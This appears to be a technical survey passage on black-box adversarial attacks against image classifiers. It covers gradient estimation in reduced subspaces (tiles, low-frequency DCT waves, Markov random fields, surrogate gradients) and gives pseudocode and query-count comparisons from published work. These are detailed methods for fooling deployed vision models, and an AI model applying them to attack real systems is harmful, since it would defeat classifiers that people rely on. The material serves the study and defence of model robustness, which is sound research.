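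Yan and his co-authors took this as evidence that the attack problem has fewer dimensions than one might suspect, but a simpler explanation is that most attacks probably succeed well before they reach the limit set by the subspace. A random subspace of 500 dimensions captures about 16% of the gradient's squared length, and searching it is as efficient as searching the full space until the attack needs a squared cosine with the gradient above 0.16. In much smaller subspaces, this limit is low enough to make some attacks fail.

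By the same reasoning, an attacker who measures fewer than m directions gains from adding a dimension to the subspace only if it holds more of the gradient than the present average of ρ/m. A random dimension holds 1/d on average, which in the example with 8 × 8 tiles is a sixteenth of ρ/m. Yan and colleagues saw this with their main method, which searches among the gradients of other networks. Adding random vectors to the set didn't help much.

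### The break-even point for tiles

For tiles of k × k pixels, d/m is k², and √ρ is the cosine similarity between the gradient and its block average, which Ilyas and colleagues measured on ImageNet. The gain is therefore

gain = k² · cos²

Using k × k tiles saves queries whenever the cosine similarity exceeds 1/k. This threshold is 0.5 for 2 × 2 tiles and 0.125 for 8 × 8 tiles. The similarity also falls as tiles grow, so the best tile size depends on how quickly it falls.

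In the one-dimensional model of a convolutional layer, three-pixel tiles give a gain of 2.1 with the averaging filter alone and 1.4 with both filters. With the difference filter alone, the gain is one third, so an attacker using tiles would need three times as many queries as one using independent noise.

Averaging the captured share over pictures can make the saving look larger than it is. Suppose the 8 × 8 tiles capture 40% of the gradient on one picture and 10% on another. The average is 25%, as in the example, but the two pictures need 59 and 235 queries, a mean of 147 instead of 94. The number of queries is proportional to 1/ρ, so pictures with a low share raise the mean the most.

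### One block under each bound

If the gradient in a block of four pixels is (3, 1, 2, 2), its average is 2. The averaged gradient (2, 2, 2, 2) has a squared length of 16, compared with 18 for the original, so averaging keeps 89%. If the gradient is (3, −3, 2, −2), the average is zero and averaging keeps nothing. The entries are no smaller in magnitude than before, but they cancel when every pixel in the block changes by the same amount.

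These shares apply to an ℓ2 bound, under which the attacker divides a fixed length among the pixels. Under an ℓ∞ bound, every pixel may move by ε. If the attacker moves the whole block by +ε or −ε, whichever is better, the loss rises to first order by

ε · |Σᵢ gᵢ|

whereas the best separate sign for every pixel would raise it by

ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

Finding the best separate signs takes four slope measurements instead of one, so a fairer comparison for a single query is with a random pattern of signs on the same four pixels. The attacker can also use this pattern as it is or reverse it. The table gives the loss changes in units of ε.

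| Gradient in the block | Squared length kept by averaging | Block moved as one | Random signs, on average | Best separate signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, 2) | 89% | 8 | 3.5 | 8 |
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 25% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, −3, 2, −2) | 0% | 0 | 4 | 10 |

For the gradient (3, 1, 2, 2), the ℓ∞ attacker loses nothing by moving the block as one, because all four entries have the same sign and their unequal sizes don't matter. The gradient (3, 0, 0, 0) breaks even under both bounds. Under the ℓ2 bound, averaging keeps a quarter of the squared length in a quarter of the dimensions, and under the ℓ∞ bound, random signs do as well as a uniform move.

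### Noise that only leans towards smooth patterns

An attacker doesn't have to exclude rough patterns altogether. Noise can also favour smooth patterns while leaving some chance for the others. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived an error formula that covers both choices. They draw q independent directions u of length 1 from any distribution, multiply each by the slope along it and average the results. The formula depends on the distribution only through the matrix C = E[uuᵀ], which records how strongly the noise favours each direction. With g again scaled to length 1, and the estimate rescaled by the best constant factor, the expected squared error is 1 − F, where

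F = (gᵀCg)² / [ (1 − 1/q) · gᵀC²g + (1/q) · gᵀCg ]

F takes the place of the squared cosine. If the noise has no preferred direction, C is the identity matrix divided by d, and F = q/(d + q − 1). If the noise is uniform within a subspace, F = ρq/(m + q − 1). These match the earlier results except for the extra q − 1, which appears because directions drawn independently overlap a little, while directions at right angles do not. In the example with 8 × 8 tiles, the overlap raises the query counts from 1,505 and 94 to about 1,521 and 98. It matters more when a measurement uses many directions. After m independent directions, F is still only about half of its upper limit.

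When q is small, F is close to q · gᵀCg, and the gain over uniform noise is close to d · gᵀCg. That gain is the average squared slope along the attacker's noise divided by the average squared slope along uniform noise, and for a subspace it is ρd/m. When q is very large, F approaches the squared cosine between g and Cg, so the highest F that uneven noise can reach depends on how far C turns the gradient.

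Mixing the two kinds of noise is a poor compromise. If half of the noise variance in the example is uniform over the full space and half is uniform over the tiles, the gain falls from 16 to 8.5, while the ceiling rises only from 25% to about 27%.

Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, studied this kind of mixture for optimisation in general, with a single mirrored pair of queries per estimate. In the notation used here, the expected squared error is smallest if the search ignores the subspace when ρ is at most m/d, and stays inside it when ρ is at least (m + 4)/(d + 4). For the 8 × 8 tiles, these thresholds are 1.5625% and 1.5651%, so a mixture is best only in the tiny range between them. The lower threshold is the break-even point of the gain formula. However, an attacker usually doesn't know ρ, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues used an even mixture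 in their experiments as a hedge.

### From one estimate to a whole attack

The gain applies to the number of queries needed for one estimate of a given quality. In the example, an attacker who cuts the queries per step from 1,505 to 94 and takes the same number of steps reduces the total by the full factor of 16. If the attacker instead keeps the original number of queries per step, the squared cosine becomes 16 times as large and the cosine 4 times as large. Under an ℓ2 bound, each step of fixed length then raises the loss 4 times as much, so the attack needs about a quarter of the steps, and the total number of queries falls only by a factor of about 4, the square root of the gain.

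Cheng and colleagues made a comparison of the second kind on Inception v3, using 50 random directions per estimate, first in the full space and then in a subspace of 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 dimensions (tiles of about 6 × 6 pixels). Under an ℓ2 bound, the average number of queries fell from 1,309 to 910, a factor of 1.4, whereas a captured share of 0.25 would give a gain of 8.9, the square root of which is about 3. Both averages cover only successful attacks, and the success rate rose from 97.7% to 99.1%, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit. Still, the captured share on this network was probably well below 0.25, or the gradient changed enough during the attack to offset part of the saving.

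### Where the linear approximation fails

The derivation assumes that the attacker measures slopes exactly. Cheng and colleagues prove that the error approaches their formula as the test step shrinks to zero, if the loss is differentiable at the picture. Rounding and noise in the scores rule out very short steps, and with longer steps the curvature of the loss distorts the result. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that mirrored pairs cancel the main curvature term, but not the third-order or other odd terms.

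A good subspace reduces this problem. The typical slope along a random direction is ‖g‖/√d in the full space and ‖g‖ · √(ρ/m) in the subspace, so the subspace slope is larger by a factor of the square root of the gain. In the example, a test step of the same length changes the loss 4 times as much, which makes the change easier to distinguish from rounding errors.

For hard-label attacks, Li and colleagues proved a version that includes the curvature. On the boundary between two labels, the returned label reveals only whether a small step raises or lowers the attacker's score. The expected cosine for very small steps is then

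c · √ρ · √(q/m)

where c lies between 2/π and 1 and is about 0.8 in high dimensions. Learning only the signs of the slopes therefore raises the number of queries by a factor of about 1.6 for the same cosine, but leaves the gain at ρd/m. With 100 queries, the formula gives a cosine of 0.02 in the full space and 0.04 in the ResNet-18 subspace, although Li and colleagues give about 0.06 for the latter.

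The theorem guarantees less as the test step gets longer. The guaranteed cosine falls to zero when Lδ/(2‖g‖) reaches about 1.2/√m, where L is a limit on how fast the gradient changes with distance and δ is the length of the test step. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real estimate may still be useful beyond that point. The allowed step is longer in a smaller subspace because the slope along each random direction is a larger fraction of the steepest slope in the subspace.

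The formulas are least reliable for attacks that change whole blocks of pixels by the full ε at once. Such a step can switch so many ReLU units on or off that the gradient at the original image no longer predicts the change in the loss. The attacker may still succeed by comparing the scores before and after each step, but ρd/m is then only a rough guide to the number of queries.

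## Estimating the gradient tile by tile

An attacker can use a smaller search space without changing the method of estimating the gradient. The attacker adjusts a coarse perturbation of, say, 32 × 32 pixels, enlarges it to the size of the photograph, adds the two together and queries the classifier with the result. Each measurement then covers a patch of neighbouring pixels.

### Coarse perturbations, enlarged

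*ZOO* used this method in its attacks on Inception v3. Its coarse perturbation has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, compared with 268,203 in the photograph, and bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between them. Raising one coarse value brightens a patch about 19 pixels wide in one colour channel, with the effect fading towards the edges. The slope of the loss with respect to that coarse value is a weighted sum of the gradient entries in the patch. The attack measures 128 slopes per step, using 256 queries. That covers 4% of the coarse values, whereas 128 single-pixel slopes would cover 0.05% of the values in the photograph.

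In an untargeted test on 150 photographs, the attack succeeded on 88.9% within 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries. Its perturbations had about three times the ℓ2 norm of those from a white-box attack.

The hierarchical version of the attack begins with a coarse perturbation, because a fine one takes too many queries to adjust, and refines it in case it is too crude for a difficult picture. When the loss stops improving, the attacker enlarges the current perturbation to a finer grid. The demonstration used a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, with "grand piano" as the target label. The grid grew from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 after 2,000 steps and to 128 × 128 after 10,000. On the finer grids, the attack also concentrated its measurements on regions where the perturbation had already changed most. It first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, while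 the attack without the hierarchy still hadn't succeeded by step 20,000. A single picture isn't enough to establish how often refinement helps.

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, kept the coarse perturbation but updated all its values at once instead of measuring them one at a time. Their attack draws a random coarse noise picture, enlarges it and measures the slope along it, so a step takes two queries instead of 256. They tried enlarging the noise with bilinear interpolation and with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures to a few numbers and reconstruct them. The attacker trains the autoencoder beforehand on unlabelled pictures, without querying the target, and uses its reconstructing half to enlarge the noise.

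In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet photographs, ZOO averaged 2.2 million queries until its first success. AutoZOOM averaged 14,229 with interpolation, a 156-fold drop, and 13,525 with the autoencoder. All the attacks searched spaces of the same reduced dimension, so nearly all of the drop comes from the random directions rather than the spatial prior. AutoZOOM's first successful pictures also had about three times as much distortion as ZOO's.

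Tu and colleagues isolated the effect of reducing the dimension by running AutoZOOM with and without the reduction. It saved 35–40% of the queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They put the saving on ImageNet at 95% or more, but this figure is rough because the full-space attack never succeeded within its budget of 200,000 queries. The savings on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were similar even though the dimension fell by a factor of 4 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. The further reduction on CIFAR-10 may have lost about as much of the gradient as it gained in efficiency.

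The autoencoder helped most on CIFAR-10, where it needed less than half as many queries as interpolation in two of three settings. On ImageNet it saved only 5%. Tu and colleagues recommend interpolation as the practical choice because it needs no training.

AutoZOOM was inefficient by later standards, despite its small search space. When Cheng and colleagues ran it under a fixed ℓ2 bound on Inception v3, VGG16 and ResNet-50, it needed more queries and failed more often than a plain random-direction attack in the full space. On Inception v3, it averaged 2,443 queries, compared with 1,309 for the plain attack. The plain attack averages gradient estimates over 50 directions before each step, while AutoZOOM steps after one. AutoZOOM also tries to keep the perturbation small, which has no benefit when any size within the bound is acceptable.

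### The bandit attack

An attack that measures only one direction per step wastes most of the information it gathers if it discards its measurements after each move. Ilyas and colleagues designed an attack that keeps a running estimate of the gradient, stored as a coarse image. They based it on bandit optimisation, in which a player chooses an action in each round and learns only how well that action did. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the result is the slope of the loss along it.

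Let x be the picture under attack, v the coarse image and U(v) its enlargement, in which each value of v fills one tile. The tiles are 6 pixels on a side. For Inception v3 this gives about 50 × 50 tiles with three colours each, or 7,500 values. The attack starts with v at zero and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a coarse noise image u, with independent normally distributed values and an expected squared length of 1.
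2. Form two opposite probes, v + τu and v − τu, where τ sets the strength of the noise.
3. Enlarge both probes, add each to x after multiplying by a small number h, and query the classifier twice.
4. Turn the difference between the two losses into a correction:

   Δ = [L(x + h·U(v + τu)) − L(x + h·U(v − τu))] / (τh) · u

5. Update the coarse image with a learning rate γ. Under an ℓ2 bound:

   v ← v + γΔ

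6. Move the picture along the enlarged coarse image and project it back into the bound:

   x ← Π(x + η · U(v)/‖U(v)‖)

7. Stop if the classifier now gives a wrong label or the budget has run out.

The published pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, which would push v away from the gradient given the plus sign in step 5. Each correction to v takes two queries. The stopping test also needs the current picture's label, which requires a third query unless the attacker relies on the probes' labels.

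Under an ℓ∞ bound, the values of v must stay between −1 and 1. The attack rewrites each value as p = (1 + v)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and updates it by

p ← p·exp(γΔ) / [p·exp(γΔ) + (1 − p)·exp(−γΔ)]

before converting back with v = 2p − 1. The picture then moves by η times the sign of U(v), so each colour value in a tile goes up or down by the same amount. Ilyas and colleagues used η = 0.01 here and 0.5 under the ℓ2 bound.

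The two updates are more similar than they look. The ℓ∞ rule is equivalent to v ← tanh(artanh(v) + γΔ), so v is a running total of all corrections, passed through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. Since tanh preserves signs and the image update uses only the sign of v, the attack follows the sign of the running total.

Both probes contain v, so to first order it also cancels out of the difference in step 4. This leaves the slope along the enlarged noise, as in NES with a single mirrored pair. (The paper's definition of the loss also rescales each probe to a fixed length, which mainly makes later corrections smaller as v grows.) The bandit attack is thus close to NES with one pair per step and a memory, whereas the NES attack in the same tests used 100 queries per step under the ℓ∞ bound and 10 under the ℓ2 bound.

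If the gradient stayed constant for 500 steps, the running total would reach an expected squared cosine of about 0.063ρ with tiles and 0.0019 without them. The tiles therefore help if ρ, the share of the gradient's squared length that they capture, is more than about 3%. In a real attack, the gradient drifts as the image changes, so old corrections gradually become less useful.

### What the tiles contribute

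Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack on Inception v3 with 10,000 ImageNet pictures and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, both with tiles and with v at full size. The full-size version has the memory but no spatial prior. The published settings for the two versions differ only in tile size, so comparing their results isolates the effect of the tiles well.

| Attack | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Failure rate, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ2 | Failure rate, ℓ2 |
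|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Memory only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Memory and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

The mean query counts cover only successful attacks. Tiling lowers them by 37% under the ℓ∞ bound and 31% under the ℓ2 bound, even though the tiled attack also succeeds on harder pictures. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the average over all pictures falls from about 2,730 to 1,530 under the ℓ∞ bound (a factor of 1.8) and from about 4,910 to 3,120 under the ℓ2 bound (a factor of 1.6).

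The tiles reduce the dimension by a factor of 36, but the query count falls by a much smaller factor, as expected from the gain formula when the number of queries per step stays the same.

The memory accounts for much of the improvement over NES under the ℓ∞ bound, where it halves the failure rate by itself. Under the ℓ2 bound it lowers the failure rate by only four percentage points, and most of the improvement comes from the tiles.

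The paper's text says the full attack fails six and three times less often than NES under the two bounds, but the figures in its table give factors of 4.8 and 2.2. The text also says the full attack is 2.5 and 5 times as efficient on images where NES succeeds. The first factor matches the table (1,735 queries for NES against 703), but the second should be 2.9 (2,938 against 999).

### The exception on VGG16

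The full attack also beat NES on ResNet-50 under both bounds and on VGG16 under the ℓ∞ bound. On VGG16 under the ℓ2 bound, it failed on 17.2% of the pictures, compared with 11.6% for NES, but its successful attacks used fewer queries, averaging 594 against 1,244. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the two attacks used almost the same number per picture, about 2,210 for the full attack and 2,260 for NES.

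Ilyas and colleagues tuned the settings on Inception v3 and kept them for the other networks, and they give no memory-only result for VGG16. We therefore can't conclude that VGG16's gradient is too rough for the tiles.

Cheng and colleagues later ran both versions on all three networks under an ℓ2 bound. On VGG16, NES failed on 1.3% of the pictures and the memory-only attack on 6.0%. Adding tiles to the memory-only attack lowered its failure rate to 5.1% and cut its mean number of queries from 584 to 278. Tiles also reduced failures and queries on Inception v3 and ResNet-50. Cheng and colleagues allowed larger perturbations, with an ℓ2 length of about 12 on VGG16, whereas Ilyas and colleagues describe 4 as typical. Still, the results suggest that the memory or its untuned settings caused the exception. The memory may cause failures because its running total never discards old corrections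 and can keep pushing in a direction that has stopped working.

### A softer alternative to tiles

Tiling forces all pixels in a block to change together and treats pixels on either side of a tile's border as unrelated. Sahu and colleagues instead use a Gaussian Markov random field, which makes similar neighbours more likely without requiring them to be identical. In its simplest form, the field's inverse covariance matrix Λ has only two parameters, α on the diagonal and β for adjacent pixels.

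To fit the model, the attacker collects noisy gradient estimates from a few other pictures and computes their sample covariance S. The best parameters minimise

tr(SΛ) − log det Λ

which is the usual maximum-likelihood criterion for a normal distribution. For VGG16, Λ has 150,528 rows and columns, so computing its determinant directly is out of the question. But multiplying a picture by Λ amounts to sliding a small filter across it, with α at the centre and β on the four sides. The trace then needs only a convolution of each estimate with this filter. The determinant is also easy, because waves are the eigenvectors of such an operation, if one ignores the picture's borders. A wave with horizontal frequency a and vertical frequency b has the eigenvalue

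α + 2β cos a + 2β cos b

and log det Λ is the sum of the logarithms of these values. For an N × N picture, a fast Fourier transform reduces the work from the order of N⁶ to N² log N. Newton's method then finds the parameters in a few steps.

Under this model, the variance of the gradient along a wave is 1 divided by the wave's eigenvalue. If β is negative, slow waves have the smallest eigenvalues, so they are expected to make up the largest share of the gradient. With α = 1 and β = −0.2, the slowest wave has nine times the variance of the fastest. The published settings for MNIST, which also include a parameter for diagonal neighbours, give a ratio of about 24. The model makes rough patterns less likely but does not exclude them.

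During the attack, the attacker measures the loss differences y along q probes, which form the rows of a matrix X. If the measurements have noise variance σ², the best estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = Λ⁻¹Xᵀ(σ²I + XΛ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹ y

The matrix in brackets has only q rows, so it is easy to invert, and Λ⁻¹ can be applied with the Fourier transform. If Λ is the identity and σ is zero, ĝ is the least-squares estimate. With a fitted Λ, the factor Λ⁻¹ acts as a blur, so a slope measured at one pixel also changes the estimates for its neighbours. The attack takes a single step of size ε along the signs of ĝ.

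In practice, Sahu and colleagues probe with the lowest-frequency waves rather than random noise or single pixels, because the model predicts that the gradient's largest components lie along these waves. With these probes, the covariance has less effect on the estimate. Λ⁻¹ only rescales each wave and mixes its colour channels, so the estimate remains a weighted sum of the waves already measured. The fitted parameters change the weights but can't add detail that the probes missed.

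Sahu and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries. They included NES with slow waves in place of independent noise, and the Parsimonious attack of Moon, An and Song (2019), which searches for the best way to move whole blocks of pixels by +ε or −ε instead of estimating gradients. The table gives the failure rate, followed by the mean number of queries for successful attacks.

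| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 27.5%, 453 | 44.4%, 464 | 55.0%, 448 |
| NES with slow waves | 15.6%, 395 | 29.5%, 406 | 46.4%, 418 |
| Bandit attack with tiles | 14.2%, 141 | 22.5%, 190 | 31.6%, 204 |
| Markov random field | 4.8%, 57 | 8.0%, 84 | 25.0%, 170 |
| Parsimonious | 0.9%, 165 | 2.7%, 179 | 20.1%, 254 |

The Markov random field attack beats the tiled bandit attack on every measure, and fitting its parameters adds only about 0.2 queries per picture. The comparison somewhat favours the Markov random field attack, because Sahu and colleagues chose its settings by grid search for these networks, while the bandit attack ran with settings taken from tests with ten times the budget.

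A better estimate of the gradient can't fully explain these results. On MNIST, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient was around 0.3 after 40 queries and around 0.2 after 200, yet the attack succeeded more often with more queries. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the attack outperformed the one-step white-box attack because the covariance adds information from other images. Step size probably matters too, because a smooth perturbation may do more damage at full size than the gradient at the original image predicts.

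### Tiles and a surrogate's gradient

An attacker who has another classifier for the same task can compute its gradient without querying the target. Cheng and colleagues combined such a surrogate gradient with tiles. Let s be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. Each probe is

u = √λ · s + √(1 − λ) · w

where w is random tile noise, also of length 1, after removing its component along s. The weight λ lies between 0 (only tile noise) and 1 (only the surrogate's gradient).

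The best λ depends on the cosine a between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. One extra query gives the slope along s, which equals a times the length of the target's gradient. To estimate that length, the attack measures slopes along ten random directions in the full space. The average squared slope, multiplied by the number of dimensions d, estimates the squared length. The length changes slowly, so the attack repeats these measurements only every ten steps. It estimates the captured share ρ of the tiles in a similar way and chooses the λ that minimises the expected error.

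If the surrogate is good enough, λ reaches 1 and the attack follows the surrogate's gradient without measuring any further directions in that step. With 50 directions per estimate on Inception v3 and no tiles, this happens once a exceeds about 0.019. The threshold is low because 50 random directions in the full space give a very poor estimate of the gradient. Tiles improve this estimate, which raises the threshold to about 0.036 if they capture 10% of the gradient's squared length.

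Cheng and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate and attacked 1,000 ImageNet images under an ℓ2 bound, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the mean number of queries for successful attacks, with failure rates in brackets.

| Target | Neither | Tiles | Surrogate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 (2.3%) | 910 (0.9%) | 745 (1.9%) | 649 (0.9%) |
| VGG16 | 749 (0.2%) | 372 (0.0%) | 331 (0.4%) | 250 (0.2%) |
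| ResNet-50 | 673 (0.4%) | 429 (0.3%) | 265 (0.4%) | 232 (0.4%) |

The surrogate saves more queries than the tiles on all three networks. Its advantage is largest on ResNet-50, which has a similar design to the surrogate. Adding tiles to the surrogate saves only a further 12–24% of the queries, whereas tiles alone save 30–50%. If the two savings were independent, they would multiply, and the combined attack would need about 518, 164 and 169 queries on the three networks instead of 649, 250 and 232.

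The query savings from the surrogate and the tiles probably overlap because the surrogate is most useful early in the attack. In those steps λ is often close to 1, so there is little random search for the tiles to improve. As the attack changes the image, the surrogate's gradient becomes less reliable and λ falls, leaving more random search for the tiles to improve.

The choice of λ also affects the query count. With tiles and a fixed λ of 0.5, the attack on Inception v3 needed 1,047 queries on average, more than with tiles alone. A fixed λ of 0.05 reduced the average to 754, compared with 649 for the adaptive weight.

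### Attacks that don't estimate gradients

By 2020, attacks that search directly among blocks of pixels were outperforming the tiled bandit attack. In tests on VGG16 by Sahu and colleagues, the Parsimonious attack failed on 0.9% of the pictures and the bandit attack on 14.2%. The Markov random field attack had the highest success rate at budgets below about 450 queries. Even at a budget of 1,000, it used fewer queries per picture on average, counting each failure as 1,000 queries. But Parsimonious succeeded more often at the larger budgets, because the Markov random field attack takes only a single step and cannot correct its course.

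A bandit attack uses its queries to test small changes and estimate the gradient. Parsimonious and the later Square Attack, which changes square patches at random positions, also rely on the assumption that neighbouring pixels should move together, but they search directly for a perturbation instead of estimating the gradient. Each query in a direct search tries a perturbation at or near full strength, so it may itself be an adversarial example. The attacker also learns how the loss responds to a change of the size the attack will use, without relying on a linear approximation.

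## Searching among low-frequency cosine waves

An attacker can also make neighbouring pixels change together by building the perturbation from low-frequency waves of brightness, which change little from one pixel to the next and, unlike tiles, have no borders. The usual tool is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites a picture as a sum of waves sorted by frequency, so the attacker can keep the low-frequency waves and drop the rest.

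### The discrete cosine transform

Number the pixels in a row from 0 to d − 1 and call their values Xᵢ. The DCT turns them into d coefficients:

Vⱼ = Nⱼ · Σᵢ Xᵢ · cos[ (π/d) · (i + ½) · j ]

The coefficient Vⱼ measures how much of wave j the row contains. Wave 0 is flat, and wave j goes through j half-cycles from one end of the row to the other. The constant Nⱼ is √(1/d) for j = 0 and √(2/d) for all other waves, which gives every wave a length of 1. The inverse transform adds the waves up again:

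Xᵢ = Σⱼ Nⱼ · Vⱼ · cos[ (π/d) · (i + ½) · j ]

The row (10, 11, 13, 14), for example, has the coefficients 24, −3.15, 0 and 0.22. The squares of the pixel values add up to 586, and so do the squares of the coefficients, because the waves are orthogonal. The two lowest-frequency waves account for nearly all of that total. Setting the other two coefficients to zero and inverting the transform gives (9.94, 11.15, 12.85, 14.06), which is close to the original row.

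To transform a whole image, the attacker applies the DCT to every row and then to every column of the result, separately for each colour channel. Each coefficient corresponds to the product of a vertical and a horizontal wave. The DCT of an input gradient gives the slope of the loss along each of these waves. The captured share ρ of a set of waves is therefore the sum of their squared coefficients divided by the sum of all squared coefficients.

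### Drawing low-frequency noise

Guo and colleagues restrict the noise to slow waves with a frequency ratio r between 0 and 1:

1. For each colour, make a d × d table of coefficients and fill it with zeros.
2. Put independent random numbers into the rd × rd corner that holds the lowest frequencies.
3. Apply the inverse DCT to get a noise picture of full size.
4. Scale the noise to the length that the attack needs.

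At r = 1/8, a 224 × 224 colour image has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 free coefficients, 1.6% of the full 150,528. The highest-frequency wave that remains goes from bright to dark in about eight pixels.

Later attacks still use this approach. *GSBA^K* (2025), a score-based attack, draws its noise from the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each side of the image, which leaves 9,408 dimensions. *Projection Probability Driven Black Box Attack* (2020) searches among about 1,500 low-frequency dimensions and claims up to 24% fewer queries than the best earlier attacks.

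### Cosine waves compared with tiles

Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels also reduce a 224 × 224 picture to 2,352 dimensions, so the two methods can be compared directly. In tile noise, seven of every eight pairs of adjacent pixels lie within a tile and change by the same amount. The eighth pair straddles a border, and its two pixels change independently. The average correlation between adjacent pixels is therefore 0.875. In low-frequency noise with r = 1/8, the average is about 0.97, and there are no borders where the correlation falls to zero.

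The share of the gradient that each method captures depends on the gradient's spectrum. When the attacker keeps a third of the dimensions, the one-dimensional model of a convolutional layer gives the following shares.

| Filters in the layer | Slowest third of the waves | Three-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 79% | 70% |
| (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1) | 50% | 47% |
| None (independent gradient entries) | 33% | 33% |
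| (1, −1) | 6% | 11% |

In the first two rows, the slowest waves capture at least as much on average as any other fixed choice of a third of the dimensions, because the model's gradient has the same statistics at every position and waves are the natural basis for such a signal. Their advantage over tiles is small, though, and with the difference filter alone they do worse. Real gradients also differ between an object and its background, which the model does not account for.

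An ℓ∞ bound favours tiles because a tile pattern can move every pixel by the full ε, whereas a single two-dimensional wave reaches ε only at its peaks and has a quarter of the tile pattern's squared length. An attacker can add many waves and keep only the signs of the sum, which moves every pixel by ε again but also brings back sharp borders.

Each cosine wave covers the entire picture, so an attack that tries one wave at a time changes the object and the background together. This makes no difference to NES and other attacks that draw noise from the whole subspace, because low-frequency waves can add up to a blob in one place, just as tiles can add up to a broad gradient.

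### How few waves are enough

Guo and colleagues first added random noise to photographs, without any search, and recorded how often ResNet-50's output class changed. Low-frequency noise changed the class far more often than independent noise with the same mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value). Across the noise strengths they tried, the best ratio was about r = 1/8.

If the gradient's power falls steadily with frequency, the typical slope along the noise keeps growing as r shrinks, so the gain formula does not predict a best ratio in the middle of the range. Guo and colleagues suggest that very small subspaces contain no adversarial direction for some pictures, which lowers the overall success rate. Networks may also be less sensitive to the lowest-frequency waves, since changing a photograph's overall brightness seldom changes what it shows.

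They then asked how good a perturbation an attacker could find in the subspace with a perfect search. To test this, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using only the low frequencies.

| Search space | Dimensions | Mean squared error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100% |
| r = 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
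| r = 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| r = 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

At r = 1/8 the attack still succeeded on every picture, with 2.5 times the mean squared error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation rises from about 2.0 to 3.2, still well within the usual bounds for black-box attacks. At r = 1/32 the attack failed on almost half of the pictures. The average error was no higher than at r = 1/16, probably because it excludes the difficult pictures on which the attack failed.

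These errors also give a rough estimate of the captured share, ρ. To first order, the shortest perturbation that raises the loss by a given amount has a squared length proportional to 1/ρ. A 2.5-fold increase at r = 1/8 would then mean that the slow waves capture 40% of the gradient's squared length, for a gain of about 26. At r = 1/16, the share would be 17% and the gain 44.

Both gains are probably overestimates. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes many steps and can move towards images where smooth perturbations work well, so its results may not reflect the gradient at the original image. On ResNet-18, a subspace with four times as many dimensions captured only about a quarter of the gradient's squared length.

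### Low-frequency NES

An attacker can turn NES into a low-frequency attack by changing only how it samples the noise images. Guo and colleagues fixed the ratio at r = 1/2 and ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50. The median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, a factor of 1.8.

The ratio of 1/2 is cautious, because it reduces the dimension only by a factor of 4. Even if the low-frequency waves captured the entire gradient, the gain could not exceed 4. With the same number of queries per step, the saving over the whole attack is about the square root of the gain, here at most 2. The measured saving is close to this limit, so the discarded frequencies can't have mattered much. A smaller ratio might have saved more queries, at the risk of failing on more images.

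### The low-frequency boundary attack

The boundary attack needs a similarly small change. The attacker draws each sidestep from low-frequency cosine waves instead of independent noise and leaves the rest of the geometry unchanged. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the mean squared error was at most 0.001, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 12. With this change, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128, a factor of 3.6.

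Part of this saving comes from making fewer queries per iteration rather than from using low frequencies. The original attack queries twice per iteration, after the sidestep and again after the inward move. Guo and colleagues fixed the sidestep length at 0.2, twenty times its usual starting value, and queried only after the inward move. Halving the original attack's median to allow for this gives 2,010 queries, which reduces the saving to a factor of 1.8. This correction is rough, because the first query filters out bad sidesteps and the original attack might perform worse without it.

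The drop in the median query count exaggerates the benefit of low-frequency waves, so it is better to compare the attacks after the same number of iterations. After 4,000 iterations, the original attack had reached a mean squared error of 0.0018, averaged over 1,000 pictures. With the sidestep length fixed at 0.2, it did slightly worse, at 0.0022, so longer sidesteps alone don't help. The low-frequency attack reached 0.0005 with the same sidestep length, which shows that the low-frequency waves make a real difference.

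Guo and colleagues also wanted perturbations that survive defences such as JPEG compression and reduced bit depth, which remove much of the fine noise.

### Choosing the frequency ratio

The best ratio r varies from picture to picture because it depends on how the gradient's power is divided between low- and high-frequency waves. If a network recognises an animal mostly by its fur, much of the gradient may lie in waves that r = 1/16 excludes. For another picture, the few hundred lowest-frequency waves may contain enough of the gradient, and a larger subspace would dilute it with directions that contribute little. The attacker can't tell which case applies without querying the network.

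For the boundary attack, Guo and colleagues used Hyperband, a general method for choosing settings by running several candidates and dropping the weakest. It starts four runs on the same picture, with r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and stops the less successful half after every 250 iterations until one remains. This takes 1,500 queries, 1,000 in the first round and 500 in the second. An attacker who picks r = 1/8 in advance avoids this search but risks using a poor ratio for the picture. *GSBA^K* uses r = 1/4 throughout, with the same risk.

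### SimBA

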